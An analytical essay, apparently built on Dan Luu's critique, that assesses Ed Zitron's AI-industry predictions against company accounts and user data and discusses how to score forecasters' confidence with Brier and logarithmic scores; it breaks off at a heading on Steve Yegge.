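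*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* quotes a new estimate from the Vanity Fair interview in which Zitron brushed off the question about his mistakes. He said that without what he called the insane financialization, language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry, down from the $50 billion he had estimated in April 2025. Yet by the spring of 2026, the monthly revenue figures that OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting already came to more than $50 billion a year combined. Zitron can say that much of this revenue comes from other companies spending investors' money, but he would need to show how much. He ended the interview by warning that what comes after the bubble is "a little scarier".

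Zitron sometimes corrects himself, as he did about ChatGPT's traffic, and he gave the Financial Times a set of accounts that undercut his own argument. So far he has not changed his conclusion.

Luu defends his lack of interest in company failures by imagining an extreme case where OpenAI and Anthropic become worthless and something prevents any progress beyond the models the labs now have internally. He argues that those models would still bring a fair amount of change, and that the failures would mainly affect who gets rich. The argument holds for the technology, although models could cost more to use if investors stopped subsidizing them. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to find a crash uninteresting, because people who have never used a chatbot could also lose money if insurers and private lenders have financed the data centers.

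## Whether the reasoning holds, and the claim that big technology companies were dying

Luu judges Zitron's reasoning separately from his results, because a forecaster can have a poor record despite sensible reasoning, or a good one through luck or an intuition they can't put into words. Luu's main example of bad reasoning is a November 2024 talk in which Zitron claimed that the biggest technology companies were dying and had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

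### The November 2024 talk

Luu says he chose the talk arbitrarily. It was almost certainly Zitron's speech at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The speech was called "Why Are All Tech Products Now Shit?", a title Zitron said he hadn't written. He recommended the speech to his readers the following month, at the top of *Godot Isn't Making it*.

Zitron argues that technology companies can't grow because their products are getting worse, so the companies are desperately pushing AI into everything. He said of Meta, which owns Facebook, that "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". He also said that companies including Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow.

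Zitron had made the case at more length that June in *The Rot-Com Bubble*, and more briefly for the news site Sherwood in *Tech's biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can't solve that for them*. For decades, he wrote, technology companies had kept finding enormous new markets, such as search, smartphones, social media and cloud computing, but now they were running out of both markets and people. Only 100 million more people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. Meta had spent $36 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world that hardly anyone visited. He took the industry's embrace of an unprofitable technology as "proof that things are getting desperate".

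### Revenue and profit

Luu checks the second step against the companies' accounts. The table gives his figures for calendar years, in billions of dollars, and the two-year change calculated from them. Profit means operating income.

| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Change | Profit, 2023 | Profit, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 135 | 201 | +49% | 47 | 83 | +77% |
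| Alphabet (Google) | 307 | 403 | +31% | 84 | 129 | +54% |
| Microsoft | 228 | 305 | +34% | 101 | 143 | +42% |

In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by another 30% at Meta, 23% at Alphabet and 18% at Microsoft from a year earlier. In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, Zitron had doubted that these companies could find anything to sell that would bring "perpetual double-digit revenue growth". Since he wrote that, the slowest growth any of the three has reported was Alphabet's 14% in 2024.

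Luu considers the reply that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. In May 2024 Zitron predicted Facebook's "eventual death" without giving a date, so the prediction can't be proven wrong. But in the talk, the companies' decline was supposed to explain why they were adopting AI, and a decline that begins in, say, 2035 can't explain a decision made in 2024.

Zitron's defenders could also say that the AI bubble may have produced some of this growth, because Alphabet and Microsoft rent computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. That argument applies much less to Meta, which grew fastest of the three and earned nearly all its money from advertising.

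### Facebook's missing visitors

Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying was a fall in Facebook's monthly active users. Luu thinks the number came from Similarweb, whose website estimates Zitron also misused for Gemini and ChatGPT. *We're Watching Facebook Die*, a post from May 2024, cites Similarweb's estimate that Facebook's monthly users in the United States fell from 208 million in May 2021 to 161.4 million in April 2024. It also cites a 27% fall in monthly visitors to Facebook's website worldwide, from 1.456 billion to 1.059 billion.

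Luu thinks outside estimates of this kind give a rough order of magnitude at best. He accuses Zitron of picking a low outlier when most other estimates, and Meta's own figures, showed use rising. Zitron's May post is a little fairer than that accusation suggests. It reported Meta's own count, which rose from 2.99 billion monthly users in early 2023 to 3.07 billion at the end of the year. Zitron distrusted the company because it had just stopped publishing that number, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion, and he argued that a healthy company doesn't replace a clear measure with a vague one.

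Zitron then misread Meta's user figures. Meta had reported 2.11 billion daily active users and 3.19 billion "family daily active people" for the same quarter. Zitron found the gap of a billion confusing and brought up Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, while saying he didn't really want to compare the two. The smaller figure counts people who use Facebook, while the larger one counts people who use any of Meta's apps, including Instagram and WhatsApp. Zitron also inferred that tens of millions of people were leaving Meta's other products, because its new app Threads had gained over 100 million users while the user total had risen by only 20 million in a quarter. But that total was for Facebook alone, so it didn't include Threads users.

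The website figures have a different problem, which is that they covered only visits through a browser. Zitron acknowledged this in *The Rot-Com Bubble*, but thought apps were unlikely to matter much for many of the sites on his list. The list included YouTube, Facebook and Amazon, which people very often use through apps. It also included Wikipedia, where visits had fallen by 24.8% since 2021, nearly as much as Facebook's 27.7%. Wikipedia is a nonprofit without advertisers or a growth target, so something that affected both sites, such as the move to phones, is a likelier cause than one company's greed. Visits to Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook, were up 9.9% on the year.

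Even if accurate, the decline in users is too small to support Zitron's conclusion. Similarweb reported that the number of people using Facebook's app fell by 2.2% in a year. If Meta had lost users at that rate in 2024, it would have needed about 25% more revenue from each remaining user to reach its actual revenue growth of 22%. The loss of users would have affected revenue far less than the change in revenue per user.

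Zitron was right that Facebook was running out of new users. By his own calculation from Meta's figures, monthly users had grown by just over 7% in about three years. He also suggested that the companies were coping by making changes to "make each user journey more profitable". A company can grow that way without new users, but Zitron still concluded that growth was over.

### Prabhakar Raghavan and Google search

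Zitron's evidence about Google was the story of Prabhakar Raghavan, a computer scientist who ran the company's advertising business. Zitron had told it in April 2024 in *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, using emails that came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to Search Engine Roundtable's summary of the article, the advertising and finance teams declared a "code yellow", an internal alarm, in February 2019 because revenue was slow and people weren't making enough searches. Ben Gomes, then head of search, refused to make the product worse for profit. Raghavan replaced him in 2020, and Zitron says search has declined dramatically since.

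Google disputed part of this, calling Zitron's claim that a March 2019 update undid earlier protections against spam "baseless speculation". Zitron's reply, *In Response To Google*, called that answer unfair and ahistorical.

Luu agrees that search has serious problems and that Google has put more weight on revenue over the years. He doubts that Raghavan alone is to blame, and says the Google search engineers who commented on the article seemed to doubt it too. One former engineer wrote on Hacker News that newer search systems have hidden bugs that compound as the company adds complexity. The engineer had found a small arithmetic error that had been reordering the top results for 15% of queries since 2015, five years before Raghavan took over. Another explanation in the discussion was the volume of spam written to rank well in searches.

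Luu's own evidence is from 2013, when he worked at Google. He asked a search engineer why Google was making the background color of ads more like that of ordinary results, since an earlier study had found that users more often mistook ads for results the more alike they looked. The engineer told him that Google would make the change gradually, because people inside the company who cared about users would object if the two became nearly identical in one step. Google ran A/B tests, in which it showed some users ads that looked slightly more like results and compared what they did with what other users did. Each time, the new version made a lot more money, and each change was small enough to be hard to oppose. Luu says this is what happened over the following years, and that it would have happened no matter who ran search.

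The story supports Zitron's first step, that products got worse on purpose, but contradicts his second, that this decay keeps Google from growing. If disguising ads raises revenue, then making search worse helps Google grow. Luu allows that users might eventually leave in disgust, but Zitron claimed that Google was already desperate in 2024. Even if search stalled, Google would still have YouTube and its cloud business.

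Zitron had written as much himself. His article on Raghavan describes managers who worked "to make Google worse to make the company more money". In *What We're Fighting For*, from February 2025, three months after the talk, he listed the latest quarterly profits of Meta ($20.8 billion), Microsoft ($24.11 billion) and Google ($26.5 billion), and wrote that the business of making products worse to raise revenue was booming. It is hard to believe both that these companies are booming because they mistreat their users and that they are dying.

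Luu objects more generally to Zitron's habit of turning a company's history into a fight between a hero and a villain. Luu first stopped watching the talk after 90 seconds, when Zitron was blaming the investor Marc Andreessen for the market's obsession with growth. Luu argues that Meta, Google and Microsoft would almost certainly still be trying to grow if Andreessen had never existed. One can also ask what would have happened without Raghavan, and in 2013 Luu's engineer had more or less answered that in advance.

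### What the accounts leave open

Rising profits don't show that the products are good. In a 2025 speech to lawyers, reported in the ABA Journal's *Cory Doctorow laments platform decay, profit-hungry tech companies in ABA Techshow keynote*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that Google deliberately made search worse because it gained by doing so. This version of the decay argument predicts high profits, so Luu's figures don't count against it. Much of Zitron's writing on the "rot economy" makes the same argument without adding, as he does elsewhere, that the companies are dying.

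The third step is the claim that companies push AI because they are desperate. Google, Meta and Microsoft did put AI into products whose users hadn't asked for it, but a company with plenty of money might do this because it expects to profit or fears a competitor will do it first. Zitron's best evidence for desperation is the metaverse, where Meta spent tens of billions of dollars looking for its next big market. But even after paying for the metaverse, Meta had an operating income of $47 billion in a single year, so it could have been looking for new markets without being desperate.

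Zitron's worry about spending holds up better. In the first half of 2026, Meta's revenue rose by 30% but its profit by only 10%. Luu's figures imply that Meta's costs rose by about 45% and that it kept 36 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, down from 42 a year earlier. At its first-half pace, Alphabet would make about $160 billion in operating income in 2026, less than its planned capital spending of about $200 billion.

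Operating income may also understate what AI costs, because a company spreads the price of a chip over the years it expects to use it. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips. It subtracts $20 billion from each year's profit if it expects them to last three years, but only $10 billion if it expects them to last six. In November 2025 Michael Burry pointed out that some companies, including Meta and Oracle, were stretching these periods, and technology shares fell sharply that week, Fortune (2025) reported. If the chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than the companies assume, some of the profits in Luu's tables are too high.

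None of this would support the argument in the talk, which was that the companies turned to AI because they were failing. If AI spending now drags down Meta's profits, then a healthy company turned to AI and suffered for it. That would be a serious problem, but it would be a result of the turn to AI rather than the reason for it.

### Timothy B. Lee and the spreadsheet

Zitron's calculations about AI companies sometimes contain simpler errors. In one spreadsheet, he estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, and he took this as a hint that something was off about the company's claims. Luu quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron had left out February 1 to 10, counted March 1 to 10 twice, treated the two months from August 21 to October 21 as one, and left out the days from then until November 1. Another commenter noticed that the spreadsheet included a February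 30.

The errors in February and March roughly cancel out. The autumn errors leave out about six weeks from a period when Anthropic was growing quickly. Those weeks were worth about $0.5 billion at the average rate for the months Zitron counted, or a little under $1 billion at December's rate of $700 million a month. The corrected total is between $4.1 and $4.6 billion. Luu says the numbers work out once the dates are right, so the discrepancy that made Anthropic look suspicious came from errors in Zitron's spreadsheet.

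Juho Snellman, a programmer whom Luu quotes at length, says he used to think Zitron was incompetent, but now thinks the errors must be deliberate because they lean so consistently one way. He also says Zitron often links to sources whose contents are very different from what Zitron implies.

The spreadsheet is poor evidence of deliberate deception. Counting part of March twice overstated Anthropic's revenue, which hurt Zitron's case, and he also gave the Financial Times OpenAI accounts that undercut him. A simpler explanation is that people check results they dislike more carefully than results they like. Someone who expected Anthropic to be exaggerating would see $3.6 billion and stop checking. Over many articles, this would produce errors that mostly favor one side, without any intent to deceive. Whether the errors were deliberate matters little to a reader who wants to rely on the numbers.

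### Gemini and the claim that Google forces AI on everyone

Zitron said in the talk that the industry would push AI into everything. A few weeks later, he said Gemini could not reach 500 million users. Snell noted that these claims conflict, since Google could reach that number by pushing Gemini on its existing users.

When Gemini's user numbers rose, Zitron attributed the growth to Google's switch from Assistant to Gemini. In doing so, he conceded that pushing a product on people produces users. He also gave up a coherent defense, which was that Google would force Gemini on people and they would ignore it. That defense would have fit his view that nobody wants these products.

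Luu goes further and argues that the 750 million users Gemini reached refute both claims, since a desperate Google could easily have passed a billion. This argument is weaker, because Google may have had technical or legal reasons to move slowly, and Gemini did pass a billion the following August. The 750 million figure disproves the claim about the target but is little evidence of whether Google was desperate.

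Luu sees the contradiction as typical of Zitron. He thinks the statements in Zitron's talks and posts have little in common except that they make AI companies look bad. Piper criticized Zitron for claiming both that there are too many data centers and that too many have been canceled, and those claims also fit Luu's description.

### From weak economics to fraud

In The Argument, Piper compared Zitron's articles from 2024 and 2026 and found that he had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly made a business case. He quoted earnings calls in which companies said that AI was adding nothing to their revenue, and argued that AI firms would run out of money unless their products got much better. Piper thinks this was right at the time, but the products then did get much better. By the spring of 2026, she writes, about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts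 with a leading AI startup, and more than half of Americans used a chatbot at least weekly.

By then Zitron was focusing much more on the possibility that the companies were lying. Piper calls this "basically an admission" that he can no longer make the economic case. Her example of what replaced the earnings calls is his claim that he had looked hard for businesses really doing things with Claude and found only announcements of vague partnerships. Piper replies that Claude now runs Amazon's customer service bot and thousands of others. She adds that the productivity studies he cites are from 2024 and 2025 and looked at much weaker models.

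Her best point is that each accusation makes the next seem more likely, though all of them depend on the first. If OpenAI's revenue is fake, then its plans to spend that revenue are a pretense, and anyone who takes the plans seriously must be naive or complicit. Evidence also can't refute such a case, because any good news about a company is taken as another of its lies.

Piper overstates how clean the break was. When the interviewer in Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* asked Zitron for his core case, he began with an economic argument, that "there is no ROI in AI" (no return on investment). The suspicion isn't new either, since he brought up Enron over Meta's user counts in May 2024, when he was still making the business case against AI. It seems to have gone from a minor part of his work to the main one as the rest of his argument weakened.

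OpenAI's head of revenue also doubted Anthropic's numbers in April 2026, according to Nusca's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026), though a competitor has obvious reasons to. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed* (2026), a blog post defending Zitron, pointed to a sworn statement of March 9 in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described the company's revenue to date as "exceeding $5 billion". Anthropic was using a figure of $19 billion in public.

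These numbers measure different things. The larger one is a run rate, which a company calculates by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve. At $1.6 billion a month, Anthropic would have a run rate of $19 billion even if it had earned nothing before that month. The sworn figure was also only a minimum. But the blog is right that a run rate can lead a careless reader to overestimate a young company. Willison (2026) repeats an example from Axios, in which a consultant's client forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in one month. That month's spending would add $6 billion to a run rate.

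By the end of May the run rate was $47 billion, and Willison wondered whether Zitron, who had been extremely skeptical of $30 billion, would revise his view. Zitron had just published *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, a response to a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter and make its first operating profit, of $559 million. He objected that the quarter was barely half over. The objection was fair, since the press was treating a forecast almost as a result, but it doesn't justify the word "swindle".

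### "But you didn't address X"

Luu also found two closely related defenses of Zitron in the online discussions he read. Some people accept that a critic has refuted a few points but object that the critic didn't address another. Even more often, they say that critics attack only Zitron's style, never his arguments, and that this is all they need to know. Luu found from the timestamps that the same discussions usually already contained comments about specific errors when these claims were posted.

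His answer is that refuting Zitron takes far more work than writing like him. Snellman calls the articles a "gish gallop", a debating tactic in which a speaker makes so many weak claims that nobody has time to answer them all. Snellman had tried correcting one key mistake at a time in comments, and people complained that his replies were too long. Luu compares the tactic to a type of attack on computer networks in which a small message triggers a large response. He needed more than a thousand words for one part of the talk. He estimates that refuting the first 90 seconds alone would take him 30 to 60 minutes with every fact at hand, and two or three times as long if he had to look things up.

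Zitron wrote about 200,000 words in 2024, by his own count in *Never Forgive Them*. A speaker says perhaps 225 words in 90 seconds. If all of Zitron's writing needed as much correction as the opening of the talk, answering one year of it would take between 440 and 890 hours, or up to five months of full-time work. His writing probably doesn't have that many errors throughout, and Luu himself says it contains an occasional good and accurate point. Still, no critic is going to answer all of it, and demanding that one do so protects any writer who is prolific enough from criticism.

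Critics have to pick examples because checking everything takes too much work, but how much readers can infer about the skipped parts depends on how the critics picked. Luu chose his example arbitrarily, which is better than hunting for the worst one, but a single talk is a small sample. Zitron's defenders can also point to a real gap in the review. Luu's longest analysis covers Meta, Google and Microsoft, where Zitron's case was poor. Luu says much less about whether OpenAI can pay for the computing it has ordered, where Zitron's case is stronger, and admits that the question doesn't interest him.

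Other defenders ask why nobody criticizes the people who exaggerate what AI can do. A reader told Piper that AI was supposed to have cured cancer by now, and that a $100 subscription worth the money was a much smaller promise. Luu replies that he criticized such people in his 2022 review of futurists, and that their errors don't make Zitron any less wrong.

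## How sure Zitron sounded, and how to score it

A forecaster makes a worse mistake by being wrong when nearly certain than by being wrong about something they called slightly more likely than not. Luu thinks Zitron was repeatedly wrong when he sounded nearly certain. He cites Zitron's remarks that Google should have fired Sundar Pichai over Gemini's user target and that OpenAI's revenue forecasts were close to a financial crime. Luu rates several of Zitron's predictions at "6 9s or above", meaning at least 99.9999% certain. A forecaster justified in being that sure would be wrong about once in a million predictions.

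Neither remark contains a percentage. Luu inferred one from the wording, so his argument depends on whether an insult can be read as a probability, and on how to score that probability.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the logarithmic score

Calibration is how closely forecasters' stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone makes 100 predictions with 70% confidence, about 70 should come true. If only 50 do, the forecaster was overconfident. Luu writes down a confidence level for his own serious predictions so he can check his calibration later.

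The Brier score measures the error in a prediction as (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their predictions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who saw a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of 2016. He was, so the score was (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If he had fallen, it would have been 0.36. Some definitions add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

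Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average than that has done worse than if they had always said 50%. A wrong forecast scores 0.49 if it was made with 70% confidence, 0.81 at 90% and about 0.98 at 99%.

Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 99% gives 0.29, because the small gain when the event happens doesn't make up for the large loss when it doesn't.

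The Brier score barely changes between very high levels of confidence. A wrong forecast at 99% scores 0.98 and one at 99.9999% scores almost 1, although the second forecaster claimed to be 10,000 times less likely to be wrong. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly. It is −ln(q), where ln is the natural logarithm and q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69. A wrong forecast at 99% gave what happened a probability of 0.01, so it scores 4.6, while one at 99.9999% scores 13.8. A wrong forecast at 100% scores infinity.

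This is useful when forecasters state their own probabilities, but it is a drawback when a grader has to guess them, because the score then depends heavily on whether the grader takes Zitron's strongest remarks to mean 99% or 99.9999%. The Brier score is safer for Zitron because it comes out nearly the same either way.

### How often a 99% forecaster should miss

Suppose a forecaster who is right 99% of the time makes ten predictions. The chance of no misses is 90.4%, of one miss 9.1% and of two misses 0.4%. The chance of three or more is about 0.011%, or roughly one in 9,000. Someone who makes ten predictions with 99% confidence and misses three is almost certainly overconfident, provided that the predictions are independent.

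Zitron's predictions aren't independent. His doubts about Gemini's users, OpenAI's revenue and Cursor's price all rested partly on his belief that there was little demand for AI, so if that belief was wrong, they were likely to fail together. If ten predictions depended entirely on one belief with a 99% chance of being true, all ten would fail together in one set out of 100. Ten predictions at 99% produce an average of 0.1 misses per set, so however they are linked, three or more misses can happen in at most about one set in 30. That is still unlikely, but far less damning than the one in 9,000 for independent predictions.

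A more serious problem is that nobody has counted how many near-certain predictions Zitron has made. A forecaster who is rightly 99% sure of each prediction should expect about three misses in 300, but three in ten would be a terrible record. Luu's list isn't a random sample of what Zitron wrote, so it can't be used to estimate his miss rate.

Luu avoids the problem by reading Zitron's strongest remarks as claims of 99.9999% confidence. A well-calibrated forecaster who made 1,000 predictions at that level would have only about a 0.1% chance of missing any, so Luu says one miss is enough to show overconfidence. But the argument depends entirely on his reading of the remarks. Luu adds that he has never been wrong when he made a prediction with anywhere near that confidence. He doesn't say how many such predictions he has made, and a forecaster who is right only 99% of the time has an 82% chance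 of getting 20 in a row right.

Zitron's confidence about Gemini is also questionable. When he mentioned the target in *The Generative AI Con*, he wrote that there was no information about how many users Gemini had at the time. Someone who doesn't know the starting number can reasonably doubt that a company will reach its target, but can't reasonably be 99% sure that it will miss.

### How safe predictions distort an average

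A forecaster can hide bad misses among predictions that were almost bound to come true. Suppose someone gets ten bold predictions wrong at 99% confidence and 990 near-tautologies right at 99.99%. The misses add 9.8 to the total Brier score and the hits add only about 0.00001, so the average over all 1,000 predictions is just under 0.01. A forecaster who said 90% every time and was never wrong would get about the same average.

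Luu left near-tautologies off his list. He writes that they add essentially nothing to a Brier score unless they turn out wrong. That is true of the total but not of the average, because each one increases the number of predictions the total is divided by. Luu recognizes this when he imagines Zitron making an unlimited number of them.

The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem, because the same 1,000 predictions average 0.046, far better than the 0.69 for a coin flip. Checking overall calibration doesn't help much either, since the forecaster was right 99% of the time and claimed an average confidence of 99.98%. The fault becomes obvious only when a grader sorts the predictions by confidence and finds that every one made at 99% was wrong.

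Another remedy is to compare the forecaster with someone else who answers the same questions. A person who gave the safe predictions a 99.99% chance and the bold ones a 50% chance would average 0.0025, about a quarter of the first forecaster's score. The safe predictions barely affect this comparison, because both people get them right.

### Whether an insult is a probability

Zitron's defenders can object that Luu is scoring hyperbole. In *Reality Check*, Zitron tells imaginary critics that he will crush them like a bug and drown them in an icy lake. Nobody takes this literally, and his call to fire Pichai may be similar exaggeration.

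Zitron also expresses his confidence in ordinary words. In the same post, he writes that he would be "stunned" if the Japanese investment company SoftBank used $3 billion of OpenAI's products that year, and that there is "little chance" of AI suddenly becoming a remarkable source of revenue for Amazon. He writes that there is "reason to worry" about whether OpenAI will meet its current projections, which included its 2025 revenue. "Reason to worry" sounds more like 60% or 70% than 99.9999%. The 2025 figure was also among the forecasts he had likened to a financial crime the previous autumn, but those forecasts ran to 2029, so the insult doesn't show how sure he was about any one year.

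His predictions about the technology also vary in how sure he sounds. In the 2024 passages that simianwords collected, Zitron writes "I see no signs", "I believe" and "I hypothesize". A grader who gave those the same probability as the remark about Pichai would be ignoring differences in confidence that Zitron expressed.

Luu's impression of Zitron's videos also supports the defense. Luu thinks Zitron is playacting anger, because his voice, face and movements don't seem angry. If the anger is an act, some of the certainty may be too. But in a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, Zitron complains about people who think he is "getting mad as a bit", and says he has thought through every point he makes. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he also criticized other forecasters for not standing behind their predictions "with confidence", so it would be odd for him to say that nobody should take his own confidence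 seriously.

Readers disagree about what probability words mean, even when writers choose them carefully. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of studies covering 145 expressions, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average and "rare" to mean 10%, but interpretations of both varied widely. Experts disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Interpretations also depend on context. Mellers and colleagues report that most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds more probable than "a good chance" of rain.

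Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. In 1961, as Mellers and colleagues recount, the US joint chiefs of staff thought a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said they had expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought it meant something better, and the invasion failed.

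This research makes Luu's figure of 99.9999% hard to defend. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the official scales that turn words into numbers for European food safety, climate science and NATO. The strongest terms on the food safety and climate scales, "almost certain" and "virtually certain", mean 99% to 100%, and NATO's "highly likely" means above 90%. None of the scales has a separate term for 99.9999%. Readers also tend to interpret strong words as less extreme than intended and so underestimate high probabilities, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. These findings are about words such as "likely", and a call for someone's dismissal may work differently. Still, 99% is about as high as a grader can justify from wording alone.

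Luu's ranking of the statements is probably more reliable than the percentages he assigned them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people differ widely in how they interpret words for how likely something is, but that each person is fairly consistent, though some studies dispute this. If Luu is consistent, he can tell which of Zitron's predictions sound most certain even if all his percentages are too high.

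Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, are more pessimistic about scoring commentators. They point out that "could" may mean anything from 1% to 99%, and they think nobody can tell with any certainty how good a forecaster the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman is, despite his 35 years of published work. By that standard, nobody can calculate a real Brier score for Zitron either.

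A prediction can be vague about what will happen or about how likely it is. Steve Ballmer's "no chance" remark about the iPhone was clear about probability and looks badly wrong, but it is hard to judge because he didn't say what market share would count as significant, as Shortform explains in its summary of Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. Zitron's prediction about Gemini is vague only about probability, since anyone can check whether Google reached 500 million monthly users by the end of 2025. A grader can therefore mark the prediction wrong and try several probabilities to see how much the score changes.

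Tetlock and Gardner also give a reason to care about hyperbole that isn't meant as a probability. People judge a speaker's knowledge partly by how confident the speaker seems, and television producers prefer bold, decisive guests. If Zitron uses the same insults for hunches and near-certainties, readers can't tell which is which. Defending the insults as hyperbole clears him of some overconfidence, but it also means readers should ignore how sure he sounds.

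### Zitron's misses at 70%, 90% and 99%

Four of Zitron's misses are clear enough to test this way. He thought that Gemini wouldn't reach its target, that Cursor couldn't plausibly fetch $10 billion, that OpenAI would miss its 2025 revenue forecast and that the bubble would pop by the end of June 2026. The table shows what each reading of his confidence implies. The last column assumes that the predictions are independent and that the forecaster is right as often as each reading implies.

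| Confidence | Brier score of each miss | Logarithmic score of each miss | Hits needed to offset four misses | Chance of three or more misses in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.2 | 6 | 62% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 | 10 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 12 | 0.01% |

Any miss at more than 50% confidence scores worse than a coin flip, so these four misses look bad at every reading of his confidence. The fourth column therefore shows how many correct predictions, made with the same confidence, would bring the average Brier score down to 0.25 or just below. Zitron twice predicted correctly that OpenAI would raise its next round of funding, and he was also right that its Orion model would disappoint and that Sora wouldn't generate movies. Those four hits aren't enough even at 70% confidence, and his predictions that models would stop improving would add several more misses. A complete search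 of his archive might turn up more hits and more misses.

Using a single percentage for all four misses is also too crude. Zitron gave the date for the bubble when someone asked him to guess, so 70% is a fair estimate of his confidence. That figure also fits his prediction about OpenAI's 2025 revenue, if "reason to worry" is the better guide to what he thought. His claim that $10 billion for Cursor wasn't plausible sounds more like 90%, and his remark about Pichai more like 99%. With these percentages, the four misses average 0.69, compared with 0.49 if all were scored at 70% and 0.98 if all were scored at 99%.

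The charge of extreme overconfidence depends much more on how sure we take Zitron to have been. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect four misses from about 13 predictions made at 70% confidence, 40 at 90% or 400 at 99%. Zitron has certainly made more than 13 predictions and may well have made 40, so if he was 70% or 90% sure, these four misses alone wouldn't show that he was overconfident. If he was 99% sure, his defenders would need to find nearly 400 correct predictions, excluding near-tautologies, that he made with as much certainty as the one about Pichai.

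## How Zitron compares with other forecasters

Zitron's misses would look less damning if everyone else who made predictions about AI had missed as badly. Luu compares him with people who predicted other things in other decades, mostly the futurists from the 2022 review. Comparing him with people who forecast AI over the same period is a fairer test, and several writers have graded those people's predictions.

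### Fuller and Kurzweil

Luu rates Zitron's reasoning as about average for the futurists, though Zitron relies much more on anger than any of them did. That is a low standard. Buckminster Fuller, for example, suggested that people would one day travel by radio because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. In the interview that Luu graded in 2022, Fuller also argued that wealth can only increase, because wealth is energy and nobody can destroy energy. Zitron's arguments about training data and hallucinations at least started from real problems, so his reasoning is probably better than Fuller's.

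Luu thinks Kurzweil is the closest match to Zitron in style. Both use numbers that make their arguments look solid until someone who knows the subject checks them. Kurzweil keeps predicting endless progress, while Zitron keeps predicting none. When one of these predictions fails, either forecaster can make a similar one with a later date.

The two also made opposite mistakes about S-curves. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that any single technology eventually levels off, but he assumed that a new one would always arrive to keep growth exponential. Zitron saw the gains from training on more text level off and assumed that no other method would take over. Luu criticized Kurzweil for looking at the shape of the curve instead of the mechanism behind it, and so missing what chip engineers already expected. Zitron made much the same mistake in December 2024, when he dismissed reasoning models that were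 already available.

The comparison with Kurzweil is less fair on persistence, because Zitron had little time to learn from his results. Kurzweil used the same method in books from 1990, 1999 and 2005, after many of his earlier predictions had failed. Zitron's predictions about capability began in February 2024, and the record Luu reviewed ends in November 2025. Still, Zitron's forecast in August 2026 was much the same as in March 2024.

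Zitron's position is worse than Kurzweil's in one respect, because a prediction that progress has already stopped can't come true late. Luu notes that futurists like Kurzweil can say that a quarter of their predictions came true, though two to 20 times later than they expected.

### Paul Ehrlich

Luu wondered what people do after a run of failed predictions like Zitron's, so he looked up Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation. He took most of Ehrlich's record from Wikipedia. Ehrlich wrote that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but India's harvests rose sharply and people there ate more even as the population doubled. In 1970 he warned that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct within ten years. The next year he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later admitted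 he would have lost the bet, but added that England was having "all kinds of problems, just like everybody else".

Luu had expected to find Ehrlich later claiming that his warnings had prevented the famine or that the world had been lucky. Instead, Ehrlich published *The Population Explosion* in 1990, said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today", and went on predicting a crisis this decade. He died in 2026. Luu sees the same pattern in Zitron and suggests that he may keep predicting the end of AI progress for another 50 years.

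Ehrlich's career shows that someone can hold a failed position for half a century and stay famous. Luu looked up no one else, so the example doesn't show how common this is, and it is weak evidence of what Zitron will do. Zitron has already conceded that models can do more than they used to. If he holds his position anyway, he will also have less of an excuse than Ehrlich, who could say that his warnings of famine prompted people to grow more food. Nobody made AI improve because Zitron said it would stop. He could have made a similar excuse about the bubble if investors had listened to him and cut back, but they spent more.

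### Steve Yegge

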